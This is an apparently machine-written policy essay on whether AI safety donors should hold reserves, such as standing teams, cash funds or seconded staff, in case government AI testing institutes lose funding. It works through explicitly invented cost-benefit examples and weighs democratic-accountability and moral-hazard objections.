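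*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) compares two options for governments. They could spend about $60 billion in advance on vaccine factories and supplies, then $5 billion a year, or they could wait for a pandemic and then build as fast as possible. The paper estimates that preparing in advance is worth over $500 billion more than waiting, because it cuts the time needed to vaccinate 70% of the world's population by more than half. A donor deciding between standing capacity and a cash reserve has a similar choice, although AI safety research is much harder to value in dollars.

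### The formula and two invented examples

Suppose a funding lapse of D years stops public work worth V a year. When support returns, the programme loses another R years' worth of output while it hires people and regains access to models. Without a reserve, the total loss is V × (D + R). A reserve that keeps a share s of the work going cuts the loss during the lapse to (1 − s) × D years' worth of output and the rebuilding loss from R to R′, so it saves V × (sD + R − R′) per lapse.

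Multiplying that saving by p, the average number of lapses a year, gives a yearly figure. The donor then multiplies by a, the chance that the reserve is available when a lapse comes, and adds q, the value of whatever the reserve produces in ordinary years. The cost is C dollars a year, each of which would have done r dollars' worth of good in the best other grant. The reserve pays when:

a × p × V × (sD + R − R′) + q > r × C

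All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Standing capacity | Cash reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Lapses per year, on average | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| V | Yearly value of the public work | $30 million | $30 million |
| D | Length of a lapse | 2 years | 2 years |
| R | Output lost in rebuilding without a reserve | 2 years' worth | 2 years' worth |
| R′ | Output lost in rebuilding with the reserve | 0.5 years' worth | 1.5 years' worth |
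| s | Share of the work that the reserve keeps going | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| a | Chance that the reserve is available | 1 | 1 |
| q | Yearly value of its work in ordinary years | 0 | 0 |
| C | Yearly cost | $5 million | $1.4 million |

If a year's output is worth $30 million and a lapse occurs once every eight years, preventing the loss of one year's output per lapse is worth $30 million ÷ 8, or $3.75 million a year. Standing capacity prevents the loss of 0.8 years' output during the lapse and 1.5 years' during rebuilding, so it saves 2.3 × $3.75 million, or about $8.6 million a year. At r = 1, that is well above the $5 million cost. At r = 2, the same $5 million would do $10 million worth of good elsewhere, so standing capacity is worth funding only if the team's ordinary work is worth at least about $1.4 million a year.

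The cash reserve prevents much less loss, 0.2 years during the lapse and 0.5 years during rebuilding, because the donor has money but no team. It saves about $2.6 million a year, which is enough at r = 1 but just short of the $2.8 million needed at r = 2. The reserve could cost $1.4 million a year if, for example, the donor kept an $8 million fund and emptied and refilled it once every eight years. Spending would average $1 million a year, and forgone returns of 5% would add $400,000.

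Cash does slightly more good per dollar than standing capacity ($1.88 against $1.73), but standing capacity does more good in total. Replacing the cash reserve with standing capacity would cost an extra $3.6 million a year and save an extra $6 million, which is worthwhile if the donor's best alternative grant does less than about $1.67 of good per dollar. If the alternative does between $1.67 and $1.88, the donor should hold cash, and above $1.88 neither reserve is worth funding. This range is narrow given how uncertain the inputs are, so the examples don't show which form is better.

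### The inputs that decide the answer

The most important comparison is between V and r. The US institute's appropriation is $10 million, so a V of $30 million would mean that each public dollar did three dollars' worth of good. If each did only one dollar's worth, standing capacity would save $2.9 million a year and would not be worth its cost even at r = 1. A donor who believes that public testing returns three dollars per dollar spent should also ask why private safety grants would return only one or two. At r = 3, the two reserves would have to save $15 million and $4.2 million, and both would fall far short.

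The donor could answer that V is an average, while r concerns the next grant. A government institute may do a few unusually valuable things, such as testing a model that officials are about to restrict, while the next private grant goes to a project that narrowly missed the last funding round. This argument is plausible for some of the institute's work, but it is a weak defence of a reserve that would pay for research private laboratories already do.

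New wealth may reduce r. In global health, the cost of saving one more child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more as technology founders' donations arrive, according to Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*. Charities fund the cheapest measures first, so later donations achieve less per dollar. If a donor's best alternative were malaria nets, a rise to $15,000 would cut r by two-thirds, and a reserve that had failed at r = 2 would pass comfortably. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, so r may not fall immediately.

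The evidence on r in AI safety is mixed. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the field in August 2026 alone and still expects to reject many proposals, including some good ones, which suggests a high r. But it also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so extra money for ordinary grants may achieve little. A standing team would need the same scarce people, and the field would lose the work they would otherwise have done, which could be worth far more than their salaries.

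The frequency of lapses, p, is almost unknown. Glennerster and colleagues faced a similar problem because severe pandemics are rare and old ones happened before antibiotics. They used records going back to 1600 to estimate how likely an epidemic is to be large, and the most recent 20 years to estimate how often epidemics of any size occur. They estimated a roughly 1% yearly chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19. A donor could use the same method, estimating the severity of lapses from the long history of other agencies and their frequency from the recent record. This would work only if lapses at AI testing institutes follow much the same pattern as those at older agencies.

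The US institute has not lost its appropriation since its founding in 2023, but three years is too short a record to show, on its own, how often such losses occur. If losses arrive at random, the chance of three years without one is 37% at an average of one loss every three years, 69% at one every eight years, and 86% at one every 20 years. The record is therefore compatible with all three rates. Standing capacity would clearly be worth its cost at one loss every three years, but not at one every 20 years, when it would save only $3.5 million a year.

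Counting the 2026 publication halt as a lapse would raise p, but the halt did not stop all the institute's work. Suppose published assessments account for a quarter of V, the halt lasts six months, a private team replaces 40% of the lost value, and the institute has nothing to rebuild afterwards. Even if such a halt happened every three years, the team would preserve only $500,000 of value a year on average. Donors should therefore worry more about whether a disruption would break up an institute's staff than about how often politicians disrupt its work.

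About two-thirds of the saving from standing capacity comes from faster rebuilding, the input with the least direct evidence. If R were one year of output instead of two, the saving would fall to $4.9 million, just below the cost. The biomedical studies suggest that few people leave because of a modest funding gap, which points to a low R. But R could be much higher for a small testing team that loses its only specialist or its access to unreleased models.

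The value of a also needs care, because it is the chance that a donor still has the money, and is willing to spend it, after a lapse. Reducing a from 1 to 0.7 cuts the saving from standing capacity from $8.6 million to about $6.0 million. At r = 1, standing capacity is still worth its cost, but the net saving falls from $3.6 million to $1 million a year.

Foundations that helped scientists after the federal cuts of 2025 give some reason for optimism about how quickly philanthropy can respond. Alonzo Plough of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation told WHYY that funders had organised emergency responses very quickly, though the same report describes them as banding together amid fear of reprisals. But applications to foundation programmes have also increased as federal money has become less dependable, according to Physics Today (2026). A reserve that looks adequate for one institute could be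 too small if the same budget fight also hits university laboratories.

Ordinary work, q, is the easiest input for a donor to improve. In the example, standing capacity at r = 2 needs $1.4 million of ordinary value from a $5 million team. The reserve would be worth funding even if the team's everyday research were only about one-seventh as valuable as the best other grant. This slightly overstates the case for standing capacity, because a team cannot do its own research and a government's work at the same time. A two-year lapse every eight years would occupy the team for a quarter of the time, so its research would have to be worth about $1.8 million in each ordinary year. A competent laboratory could still meet that easily. Redwood Research, for example, was funded by a $36 million grant for its own research when OpenAI called it in, according to Stan.

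The formula also treats p as fixed, although legislators who know about a reserve may become readier to cut.

### How short timelines change the calculation

Some heads of leading AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, treats the shift towards earlier dates as a real signal but finds that reasonable experts still disagree. It warns that many preparations may not mature in time if the shortest credible timelines are right. A reserve is one such preparation, because if funding lapses once every eight years on average, the chance of needing the reserve at all is 71% over ten years but only 31% over three.

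A short timeline also reduces the benefit of rebuilding quickly. Suppose a lapse begins three years before AI advances so far that the institute's work no longer matters, and a team produces nothing until it has finished rebuilding. Without a reserve, the institute loses all three years of output, two to the lapse and one to rebuilding. Standing capacity reduces the loss to 1.7 years, saving 1.3 years instead of the 2.3 it would save on a longer timeline. The cash reserve saves only 0.2 years instead of 0.7, because rebuilding would continue past the end of the three years with or without it.

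If every lapse came at that point, standing capacity would save an average of $4.9 million a year, almost its cost, while cash would save $750,000, about half its cost. Short timelines therefore hurt both forms, but cash more. They could also raise V, since testing is worth more when each new model is more dangerous, and the savings from both forms would rise in proportion.

The larger effect is probably on r. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, turns out well. Each year the funder spends some of its capital on research and on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. With a median AGI arrival date of 2030, the best spending rate over the rest of the decade was about 25% to 35% of capital a year, depending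 on the problem's difficulty. With a median of 2050, it was about 5% to 15%. AI safety funders were then spending at most 3%.

A donor spending at those rates would soon have little left in reserve. If it spent 30% of its remaining capital each year and earned nothing on the rest, it would have about 6% left after eight years, the average wait for a lapse in the examples. The modellers guessed the inputs and encourage readers to substitute their own. The model also includes no government programme that could lapse, so although it provides evidence about what is lost by waiting, it provides none about the benefit of insurance.

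*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model and finds a much slower optimal spending rate, about 3% of capital a year in the decades before the median arrival date and nothing if AGI is very unlikely this decade. The gap may be partly because this model assigns value to money left over at the end, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about AGI going well. A donor with other causes to support after AGI arrives has more reason to hold cash.

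Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a period when funders know that AGI is close and can spend quickly. An alarm in which funders spent 20% of their money over a year improved the outcome by 56% compared with no alarm. But the possibility of an alarm also increased the best rate of spending beforehand, perhaps because last-minute money achieves more when there is already a field to spend it on. A donor who expects short timelines should therefore lean towards funding teams that are useful now and could take over public work if necessary, rather than holding cash.

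### Which forms meet which kind of volatility

The table compares six forms of standing capacity or cash against the five kinds of volatility: changes in money, mandate, leadership and staff, publication, and independence.

| Form | Most useful against | Least useful against |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge grants | Short gaps in money | A changed mandate, or a long lapse |
| Multi-year core funding | Changes in money, mandate or publication | Loss of expert advice inside government |
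| Endowed institutes | The same changes, even if the donor loses interest | Loss of access that companies or officials control |
| Seconded staff | Shortages of government staff | Publication bans and loss of independence |
| Co-funding with a continuation clause | A government partner's withdrawal | Changes inside the government's own institute |
| Public archives | Removal of published methods and data | A halt to new tests |

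Bridge grants are the simplest use of a cash reserve. In April 2025 Vanderbilt University began offering three to six months of support to researchers who had received a termination or stop-work order on a federal grant, according to the university's *Provost launches Discovery Bridge Funding Program* (2025). This support suits a late payment or a legal dispute that ends quickly, but it would cover at most a quarter of the two-year lapse in the examples. The W. M. Keck Foundation offered two-year grants to 75 pairs of faculty members and doctoral students in California. The foundation's *WMKF Bridge Funding Initiative* calls this a one-time programme, so researchers can't count on it in the next lapse.

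A bridge grant is wasted if the recipient has no later funding or job to move to. The University of Arizona supports only researchers who have other funding or proposals pending because, as Díaz de la Rubia told Inside Higher Ed, "the bridge has to go somewhere". That standard would justify a grant to an evaluator who loses a government post, since she could probably find one at a private testing organisation within months, but not paying former officials to wait for an institute that the government has no plan to reopen.

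Multi-year core funding pays for standing capacity. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing power it needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. Resolution can continue alignment research whatever a government does to its own institute, and no minister can change Resolution's mandate. But it initially depends on a single donor, Coefficient Giving.

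A donor could use that structure as insurance. The base would pay for a laboratory's normal research, plus a little extra to keep up with a government's testing methods, and the conditional part would become available if the government stopped testing. The donor would not have to pay for a full replacement team in ordinary years, and the laboratory would still have people ready to start testing. A small standing team with a promise of more money could plausibly achieve much of the R − R′ of full standing capacity for much less money, though nobody appears to have tried this in AI safety.

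Endowing an institute protects its research from changes in the donor's priorities as well as the government's. The nearest example in a related field is Carnegie Corporation, whose endowment supports its nuclear security grants. Permanently replacing the US institute's budget would take an endowment of $250 million. That is a third of 1% of the stake that Anthropic has promised to its public benefit fund, since the stake would be worth about $75 billion at the company's $1.5 trillion valuation on listing.

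If AGI is likely to arrive soon, being able to afford an endowment is a poor reason to create one. An institute that spent only 4% of a $250 million endowment each year would use about $40 million over four years and leave more than $200 million unspent during what might be the most important period. Its trustees would need permission to spend the capital quickly. An endowment makes more sense for slow mathematical research, or for a donor who thinks AGI is decades away.

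Seconded staff work inside government while someone else pays them. Horizon, a non-profit, funds fellows for one or two years in full-time policy jobs in Washington, and has placed some at the Commerce Department and the White House. It pays them $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, so the best-paid fellows earn more than the most senior new post in NIST's budget request would pay. In 2026 it also recruited technical specialists to work on AI security in executive branch offices. Opportunity Desk describes that programme as a response to the government's shortage of expertise.

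This is the only one of the six forms that puts expertise where officials make decisions, which private laboratories find hard to do. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay fellows' salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes a critic who sees a conflict of interest in letting people with links to the AI industry help write its rules. Horizon replies that its fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, which is some evidence for that. But an agency that wants to end safety testing can simply stop hosting fellows, so *a* is close to zero in a hostile lapse. Fellows must also follow the same publication rules as their colleagues.

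Britain's Alignment Project is an example of co-funding. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder score full applications by its own criteria, so private partners already have some practice in choosing projects. The guidance has no procedure for a funder's departure, though the agreement each recipient signs may contain one. Recipients are normally paid monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones, so a small team could finish a month's work before learning that a partner had left.

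A continuation clause would deal with this in advance. It could name an organisation to take over selecting projects, keep the private partners' contributions in a separate account, and require the government to hand over applications and reviews. The clause would cost far less than a standing team. It would protect grants to outside researchers, but it could not keep the British institute's own testers at work.

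Public archives preserve methods, test results and data that a later team would otherwise have to recreate. They can reduce R but keep almost none of the work going during a lapse. Epoch AI's public data are the nearest example, though Epoch does far more than store other people's work. Its $68 million renewal from Coefficient Giving is more than double its support over the previous four years. A plain archive of published government evaluations would cost a tiny fraction of that. Such an archive would have been little help in June 2026, because the institute's assessments that outsiders lacked were unpublished, and the archive could not lawfully hold classified results.

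### Terms to settle before a lapse

A cash reserve needs a rule for when to release the money. Vanderbilt's rule is clear because the trigger is a termination or stop-work order from a federal agency. No comparable public document announced the halt to the US institute's assessments, which became known through unnamed sources. A donor could instead use a visible trigger, such as six months without a published assessment. A shorter period would release money during ordinary delays, while a longer one would let staff leave before the money arrived.

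Donors also have to decide when to stop covering a lapse in government funding. Nobody knows at the start whether it will last six months or become permanent, and a team's value for rebuilding the public programme disappears if the government never returns. After a year or two, donors should compare the work with other grants and ask whether the team's output alone justifies its cost.

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. A reserve that requires several grant-makers to monitor budgets and negotiate with laboratories would therefore use scarce staff time as well as money. A multi-year grant with conditions fixed in advance takes less of their time during a crisis than a cash fund that needs a new decision for every applicant.

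Each donor also has a reason to leave the reserve to someone else. Glennerster and colleagues describe the same problem among governments, because a country that builds vaccine capacity in advance leaves more emergency supply for the others. They still found that the United States would gain $61 billion by acting alone. One AI safety donor could likewise find a reserve worthwhile without partners, but a second full team would add much less than the first, since it would mostly duplicate work the first had kept going. Donors who tell one another what reserves they hold could spread their money across testing, alignment grants and staff for government instead of insuring the same $10 million institute twice.

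## Whether donors should continue what an elected government has dropped

Even a reserve that is worth its cost could be a mistake if holding it weakened public provision or overrode legitimate political decisions. The sixth premise of the case for a backstop is that holding one does neither. A democratic objection is that voters chose a government, the government changed its priorities, and wealthy donors who restore the old ones exercise power that nobody gave them. Another objection is that legislators may cut a programme more readily if they expect a donor to rescue it.

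### The democratic objection

The democratic objection needs four premises:

1. Voters authorised the government to set public priorities.
2. The government was using that authority when it dropped the work.
3. A donor who continues the work exercises public power, not just private freedom.
4. Nobody can hold the donor to account for using that power.

The first premise is true, but an election gives a government authority over its own budget and staff, not over what everyone else may study. A government that stops paying for research has not decided that nobody should do it.

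The second premise fits the US record poorly. Officials stopped the institute from publishing its assessments while the administration was asking Congress to more than double the institute's budget. Neither that decision nor the removal of Collin Burns went through Congress, which voters also elect. Congress had rejected most of the cut proposed for NIST's laboratories in 2026. A donor who published similar assessments would be opposing some officials, but not clearly the voters. Still, those officials act for an elected president, so this argument weakens the premise without refuting it. The argument would fail if a party promised to close the institute, won an election and closed it by law.

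Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Just Giving* that philanthropy currently fails democracy in many ways. He had earlier explained in *Boston Review* that giving is more than a private matter because donors pay less tax when they give and a foundation's investments grow mostly untaxed. Tax subsidies for charitable giving cost the US Treasury an estimated $53.7 billion in 2011. Reich retells a story in which George Soros told his foundation's staff that the money was his, and a junior employee answered that about half of it would otherwise have been in the Treasury.

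The subsidy entitles the public to set conditions on tax relief, but that doesn't mean foundations may fund only what the current government approves. Justice Lewis Powell rejected that idea in a 1983 Supreme Court case, arguing that tax relief for non-profits helps to limit the influence of government orthodoxy.

To support the fourth premise, Reich quotes the judge Richard Posner, who called a perpetual foundation "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody". Voters can't remove its trustees, it has no customers to lose, and grantees who want more money have little reason to criticise it. US law requires it to pay out at least 5% of its assets each year and file a tax form, but not to evaluate or explain its grants.

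Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* replies that this view of accountability is too formal, since public opinion influences federal judges even though nobody elects them either. Kathleen Enright, president of the Council on Foundations, points out in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *100 Plus Foundations Stand United as White House Goes on the Attack* that tax authorities and state attorneys general already oversee charities. But those regulators can punish a charity for fraud, not for a foolish research agenda, and public opinion has little influence on a donor who doesn't mind criticism, so the fourth premise is largely true.

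Reich accepts that foundations are plutocratic and defends them anyway. His pluralism argument is that politicians tend to fund what the median voter wants, so foundations can pay for things that only a minority values. He finds this plausible but not decisive, because the minority whose tastes get funded is rich. He thinks his discovery argument is stronger. Companies need quick returns and politicians need results before the next election, whereas a foundation can support a risky experiment for decades. Foundations funded the early work behind the 911 emergency line and Pell Grants for poorer college students before the state took over.

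The discovery argument fits the early history of AI safety, which donors funded before most governments did. It fits a backstop less well, because a backstop continues work that a government has already taken up. Reich counts government uptake as a foundation's success, after which the foundation should move on. A donor could answer that an experiment stopped after three years has not yet given a result. According to Institut Mallet's *Book Review*, Reich also defends foundations that work for justice between generations. That defence could support a backstop, because people not yet born had no vote in the election that ended the programme.

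### Research, agency staff and release tests

The objection grows stronger as a donor's money comes closer to decisions that other people can't refuse.

| What the donor funds | What the donor can influence | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | What people know | Any reader |
| Staff inside a public agency | How officials use public authority | The agency's leaders |
| Tests that decide whether a product is released | What companies may sell and the public may use | Nobody, unless a law provides an appeal |

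Donors can most easily defend continuing research that is published. *Trump's Data Cuts Could Leave Nonprofits 'Flying Blind'* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025) reports that foundations including Robert Wood Johnson and Annie E. Casey were supporting short-term remedies for the loss of federal datasets. Officials and everyone else are free to ignore such data. Both of Reich's defences apply to alignment research that anyone may read. Even Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' association that disputes his talk of plutocracy, agrees with him that institutions able to dissent from the state are valuable.

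Part of the objection still holds, because a donor who pays for most of a field also decides which questions its researchers study. Coefficient Giving provides most of the field's private money. It is also the main funder of Transformer, a news site that has argued for a stronger US institute and that discloses the funding. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* argues that pluralism and discovery only partly offset the harm of plutocratic institutions. One remedy would be to let independent scientists choose some of the grants.

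Donor-funded staff inside an agency help to exercise public authority. The agency's leaders have to agree to host them, which is a safeguard but also makes secondment a poor way to continue work that those leaders have dropped. The staff must either stop the work when told to or carry on against orders, in which case the donor is undermining an elected government from within. Pluralism does little to justify this, because an agency can follow only one policy at a time. Secondment is much easier to justify when a government wants the work done but can't match private salaries, which is the problem the US institute has in hiring testers.

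A test that determines whether a product is released binds people who never agreed to it. A wrong result could keep a useful model out of hospitals or expose the public to a dangerous one. Pluralism doesn't justify donor funding here, because there is only one release decision, and giving several testers a veto would put the strictest in charge. Discovery could justify donors paying to invent the test, but not to enforce it year after year.

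No donor has this power today, because the companies decide what to release. A legislature could supply the authority through a licensing scheme like the one in the draft Great American AI Act, but with binding results and a right of appeal. Donors could then pay for the testing without deciding who passes. However, a donor with large holdings in one AI company should not fund binding tests of that company's rivals.

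### Whether a reserve makes cuts easier

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. Here, legislators might take the risk by cutting funding, and donors would bear some of the cost.

Suppose a legislator would receive an amount of blame L for making a cut and gain a benefit B from it, such as money for a project she prefers. She makes the cut only if B is greater than L. If a reserve covers a share s of the harm, her blame may fall towards (1 − s)L. If L is 10 and s is 0.4, her blame could fall to 6, and a cut that brings her a benefit of 8 would become worth making.

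The reserve can still do more good than harm if it makes funding lapses only a little more frequent. In the invented example of standing capacity, each lapse cost $120 million in lost output without a reserve and $51 million with one, and the reserve cost $5 million a year. At one lapse every eight years, the average yearly loss was $15 million without the reserve and about $11.4 million with it, including its cost. The advantage disappears if the reserve makes lapses more frequent than about one every five years, so a donor can tolerate some moral hazard but not a doubling of lapses.

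McCarty and Sumner (2024), in *The political consequences of corporate donations for public service provision*, tested whether donations reduce blame. Participants read a newsletter about a new park in an invented American city. It stated that either corporate donations or taxpayers had paid for most of the project, and announced either a rise or a fall in property tax. Participants then imagined that the park was in very bad condition and said whether this would affect their vote for the city council. Those who read about both corporate donors and falling taxes were less likely to say that it would. Donations made no significant difference when taxes were rising.

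Blame decreased even though the donation had not improved the imagined park, which was equally bad in every version. This is worse than the formula suggests, because in the formula blame decreases only to the extent that the reserve reduces the harm. But the experiment concerned companies and parks, and only 490 of 966 participants remained after an attention check. The paper also found that large cities with more private spending on parks had higher turnout in mayoral elections. This gives no sign that donations make people lose interest in local politics, though it can't establish a cause.

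Donations may also reduce support for public spending. Werfel (2018), in *Does charitable giving crowd out support for government spending?*, found that people who had read about charitable giving in a policy area were less likely to support higher taxes and spending in that area. The effect came from liberals in the arts, and from moderates and conservatives in human services. According to the dissertation *Private contributions and public opinion*, donations may be especially likely to reduce support when people hear about them as progress towards a goal rather than as commitment to it. A foundation that announces it has solved the problem of lapsed funding may therefore reduce support for public funding more than one that says it is keeping a team together until government funding resumes.

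*Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel, 2009) finds a negative but statistically insignificant effect of donations on government grants in six years of data from almost 30,000 charities. The published version (Heutel, 2012) reports no evidence of an effect. In the 2009 version's model, by contrast, a government that cares only about a charity's total funding would withdraw one dollar for every dollar donated. Both versions find that government grants attract private donations, which suggests that closing a public programme could discourage donors too.

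The effect is much larger at public universities. Sav (2012) examined more than 1,000 public colleges and estimated that state funding fell by 83 cents for each dollar of private giving, or 71 cents at research universities. A similar study, *Private Giving Crowding Government Funding in Public Higher Education*, put the figure at 43 cents. A $10 million gift would leave a college $1.7 million better off if the state cut 83 cents per dollar, and $5.7 million better off if it cut 43 cents. These colleges may be a closer match for a government testing institute than most charities, because legislators fund them directly. But none of this research covered legislators who knew a donor had money ready in case they made a cut.

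In 2025 many foundations tried to discourage the expectation that they would replace lost government funding. The Council on Foundations said in its *Global Philanthropy Update* (2025) that philanthropy couldn't fill the gap left by cuts to US foreign aid, even as emergency funds were opening. Enright called it a "math problem" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Remain Largely Mute as Nonprofits Face Slashed Federal Funding*, because foundations gave $8 billion internationally and the government gave $49 billion. Within the US, federal support for non-profits was about three times what foundations gave in 2023, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Are Foundations Responding to Federal Cuts*. NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofits Say Foundation Funding Didn’t Meet Expectations in 2025, New Data Shows* describes one foundation whose board refused to replace lost federal money because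 it did not consider this philanthropy's role.

These statements show what foundations wanted legislators to believe, but not whether legislators believed it or made smaller cuts as a result. In a December 2025 survey of 1,533 American adults, the Institute for Governance and Civics (2026) found that political groups differed sharply on whether charities would expand if government support declined. AI safety donors also can't honestly repeat the foundations' argument that philanthropy is too small to replace government funding. All the foundations' international giving came to about 16% of US foreign aid, whereas one large donor could easily cover the US institute's whole budget.

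Officials sometimes use philanthropy to justify a cut without claiming that donors will fill the gap. On 7 February 2025, NIH capped the overhead it would pay on research grants at 15%, when its average rate had been 27% to 28% (NIH, 2025). It argued that universities accepted much less from foundations, including at most 10% from the Gates Foundation. Courts blocked the cap, according to *National Science Foundation (NSF) Imposes 15% Indirect Cost Rate Cap*. Foundations' low rates may not have caused the policy, since the administration may have wanted the savings anyway. But a budget official could similarly point to private AI evaluators who rely on free computing credits and conclude that the government pays too much for testing.

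Private donors far outspent the US institute in 2025, yet the administration still asked for more money for it the following April, which is somewhat reassuring. Donors might reduce the hazard further by keeping a reserve secret, but this would make them even less accountable, and Reich already criticises foundations for their secrecy. A better course is to fund laboratories for research that is worth having anyway and make no public promise to replace a government programme, so that legislators have less to count on.

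### How private money acquires a party label

Donors who pay for public work can also make it look partisan. In 2020 Facebook co-founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave more than $400 million to non-profits that made grants to American election offices. One of these, the Center for Tech and Civic Life, distributed $350 million to 2,500 jurisdictions. The grants paid for things like cleaning supplies and temporary staff during the pandemic, and Zuckerberg agreed with critics that government should have provided the money, according to PolitiFact.

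Republicans nicknamed the grants "Zuckerbucks" and campaigned against them. The Arizona House passed a ban on a party-line vote (WNYC, *Private Donations Helped Pay For 2020 Elections. Arizona Republicans Say No More*). No state had restricted private election funding before 2021. By August 2023, 25 states had, and Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers in 21 of them when the laws passed (Ballotpedia, *Daily Brew*, 2023). By July 2025, the total was 29 (Ballotpedia, *Laws governing the private funding of elections*).

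Sources disagree about whether the grants were partisan. WORLD's *States say no to private election funding* cites a report by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the American Enterprise Institute that found no evidence of partisan intent. The Foundation for Government Accountability, which opposes the grants, acknowledged that every applicant received one but found that places with more Biden supporters got more money per registered voter. Whether or not they were partisan, the grants kept that reputation even though every applicant received money.

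Elections are an unusually sensitive case, because they decide who governs and these grants came just before a bitter dispute over the result. The bans also blocked private money, which is different from cutting public money for elections. The episode is therefore good evidence that a backstop can lose access to public agencies for partisan reasons, but weaker evidence that it makes government support less stable. A backstop could still plausibly have that second effect in AI safety. Burns seems to have lost his post partly because he had worked for Anthropic, and a legislator who sees private testers as the other party's allies may come to see government testers the same way.

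Funding from donors of several political traditions would make the label harder to apply. National security conservatives, civil liberties groups and religious donors all have reasons to want independent tests of AI models, and the unanimous committee vote on H.R. 9363 suggests that support already exists in both parties. But a few small conservative donors would not change how people see a programme that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. They would need to provide a large enough share of the funding, and have enough say over appointments, to defend the work as their own. That would probably slow decisions and lead to some projects that the largest donor dislikes.

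### The case for a full handoff

The case for a full handoff is that public bodies gain durable support only when people depend on them. If no private team can do the job, then companies that want their models tested, agencies that need advice and researchers who use the results all have a reason to defend the government's institute. A backstop gives them an alternative. It may preserve the work through one lapse but prevent the public institute from gaining the defenders it needs to survive the next. On this view, a few bad years are worth accepting for a lasting institution with legal powers that donors can't supply.

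The history of public libraries supports the argument. Andrew Carnegie's money stimulated interest in them, which over time led people to demand state and local funding. Reich's account of discovery also favours a handoff, because he says even the largest foundations are small beside a rich state and should not sustain their successes forever. After the 2025 cuts, the Center for Global Development suggested that supporters of foreign aid could push back, and wanted foundations to acknowledge publicly that they can't replace government assistance.

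But dependence protects a programme only when the people who depend on it have political influence. The administration abruptly froze foreign aid that people abroad relied on, most of whom had no vote in the United States. Even then, dependence may not be enough. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment despite being its client. The process in the library example also took time. A community could build a library a decade late with little permanent loss, but nobody can go back and test an AI model before its release.

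The argument is therefore stronger for some functions than for others. Security agencies that rely on a government tester for classified work could become powerful defenders of its budget, so donors would probably do better to leave that work to the state. Alignment research is different because its benefits go to people in every country and to future generations, who can't lobby Congress. If donors stopped funding it, some researchers would depend more on the government, but the government wouldn't have much more reason to keep paying them.
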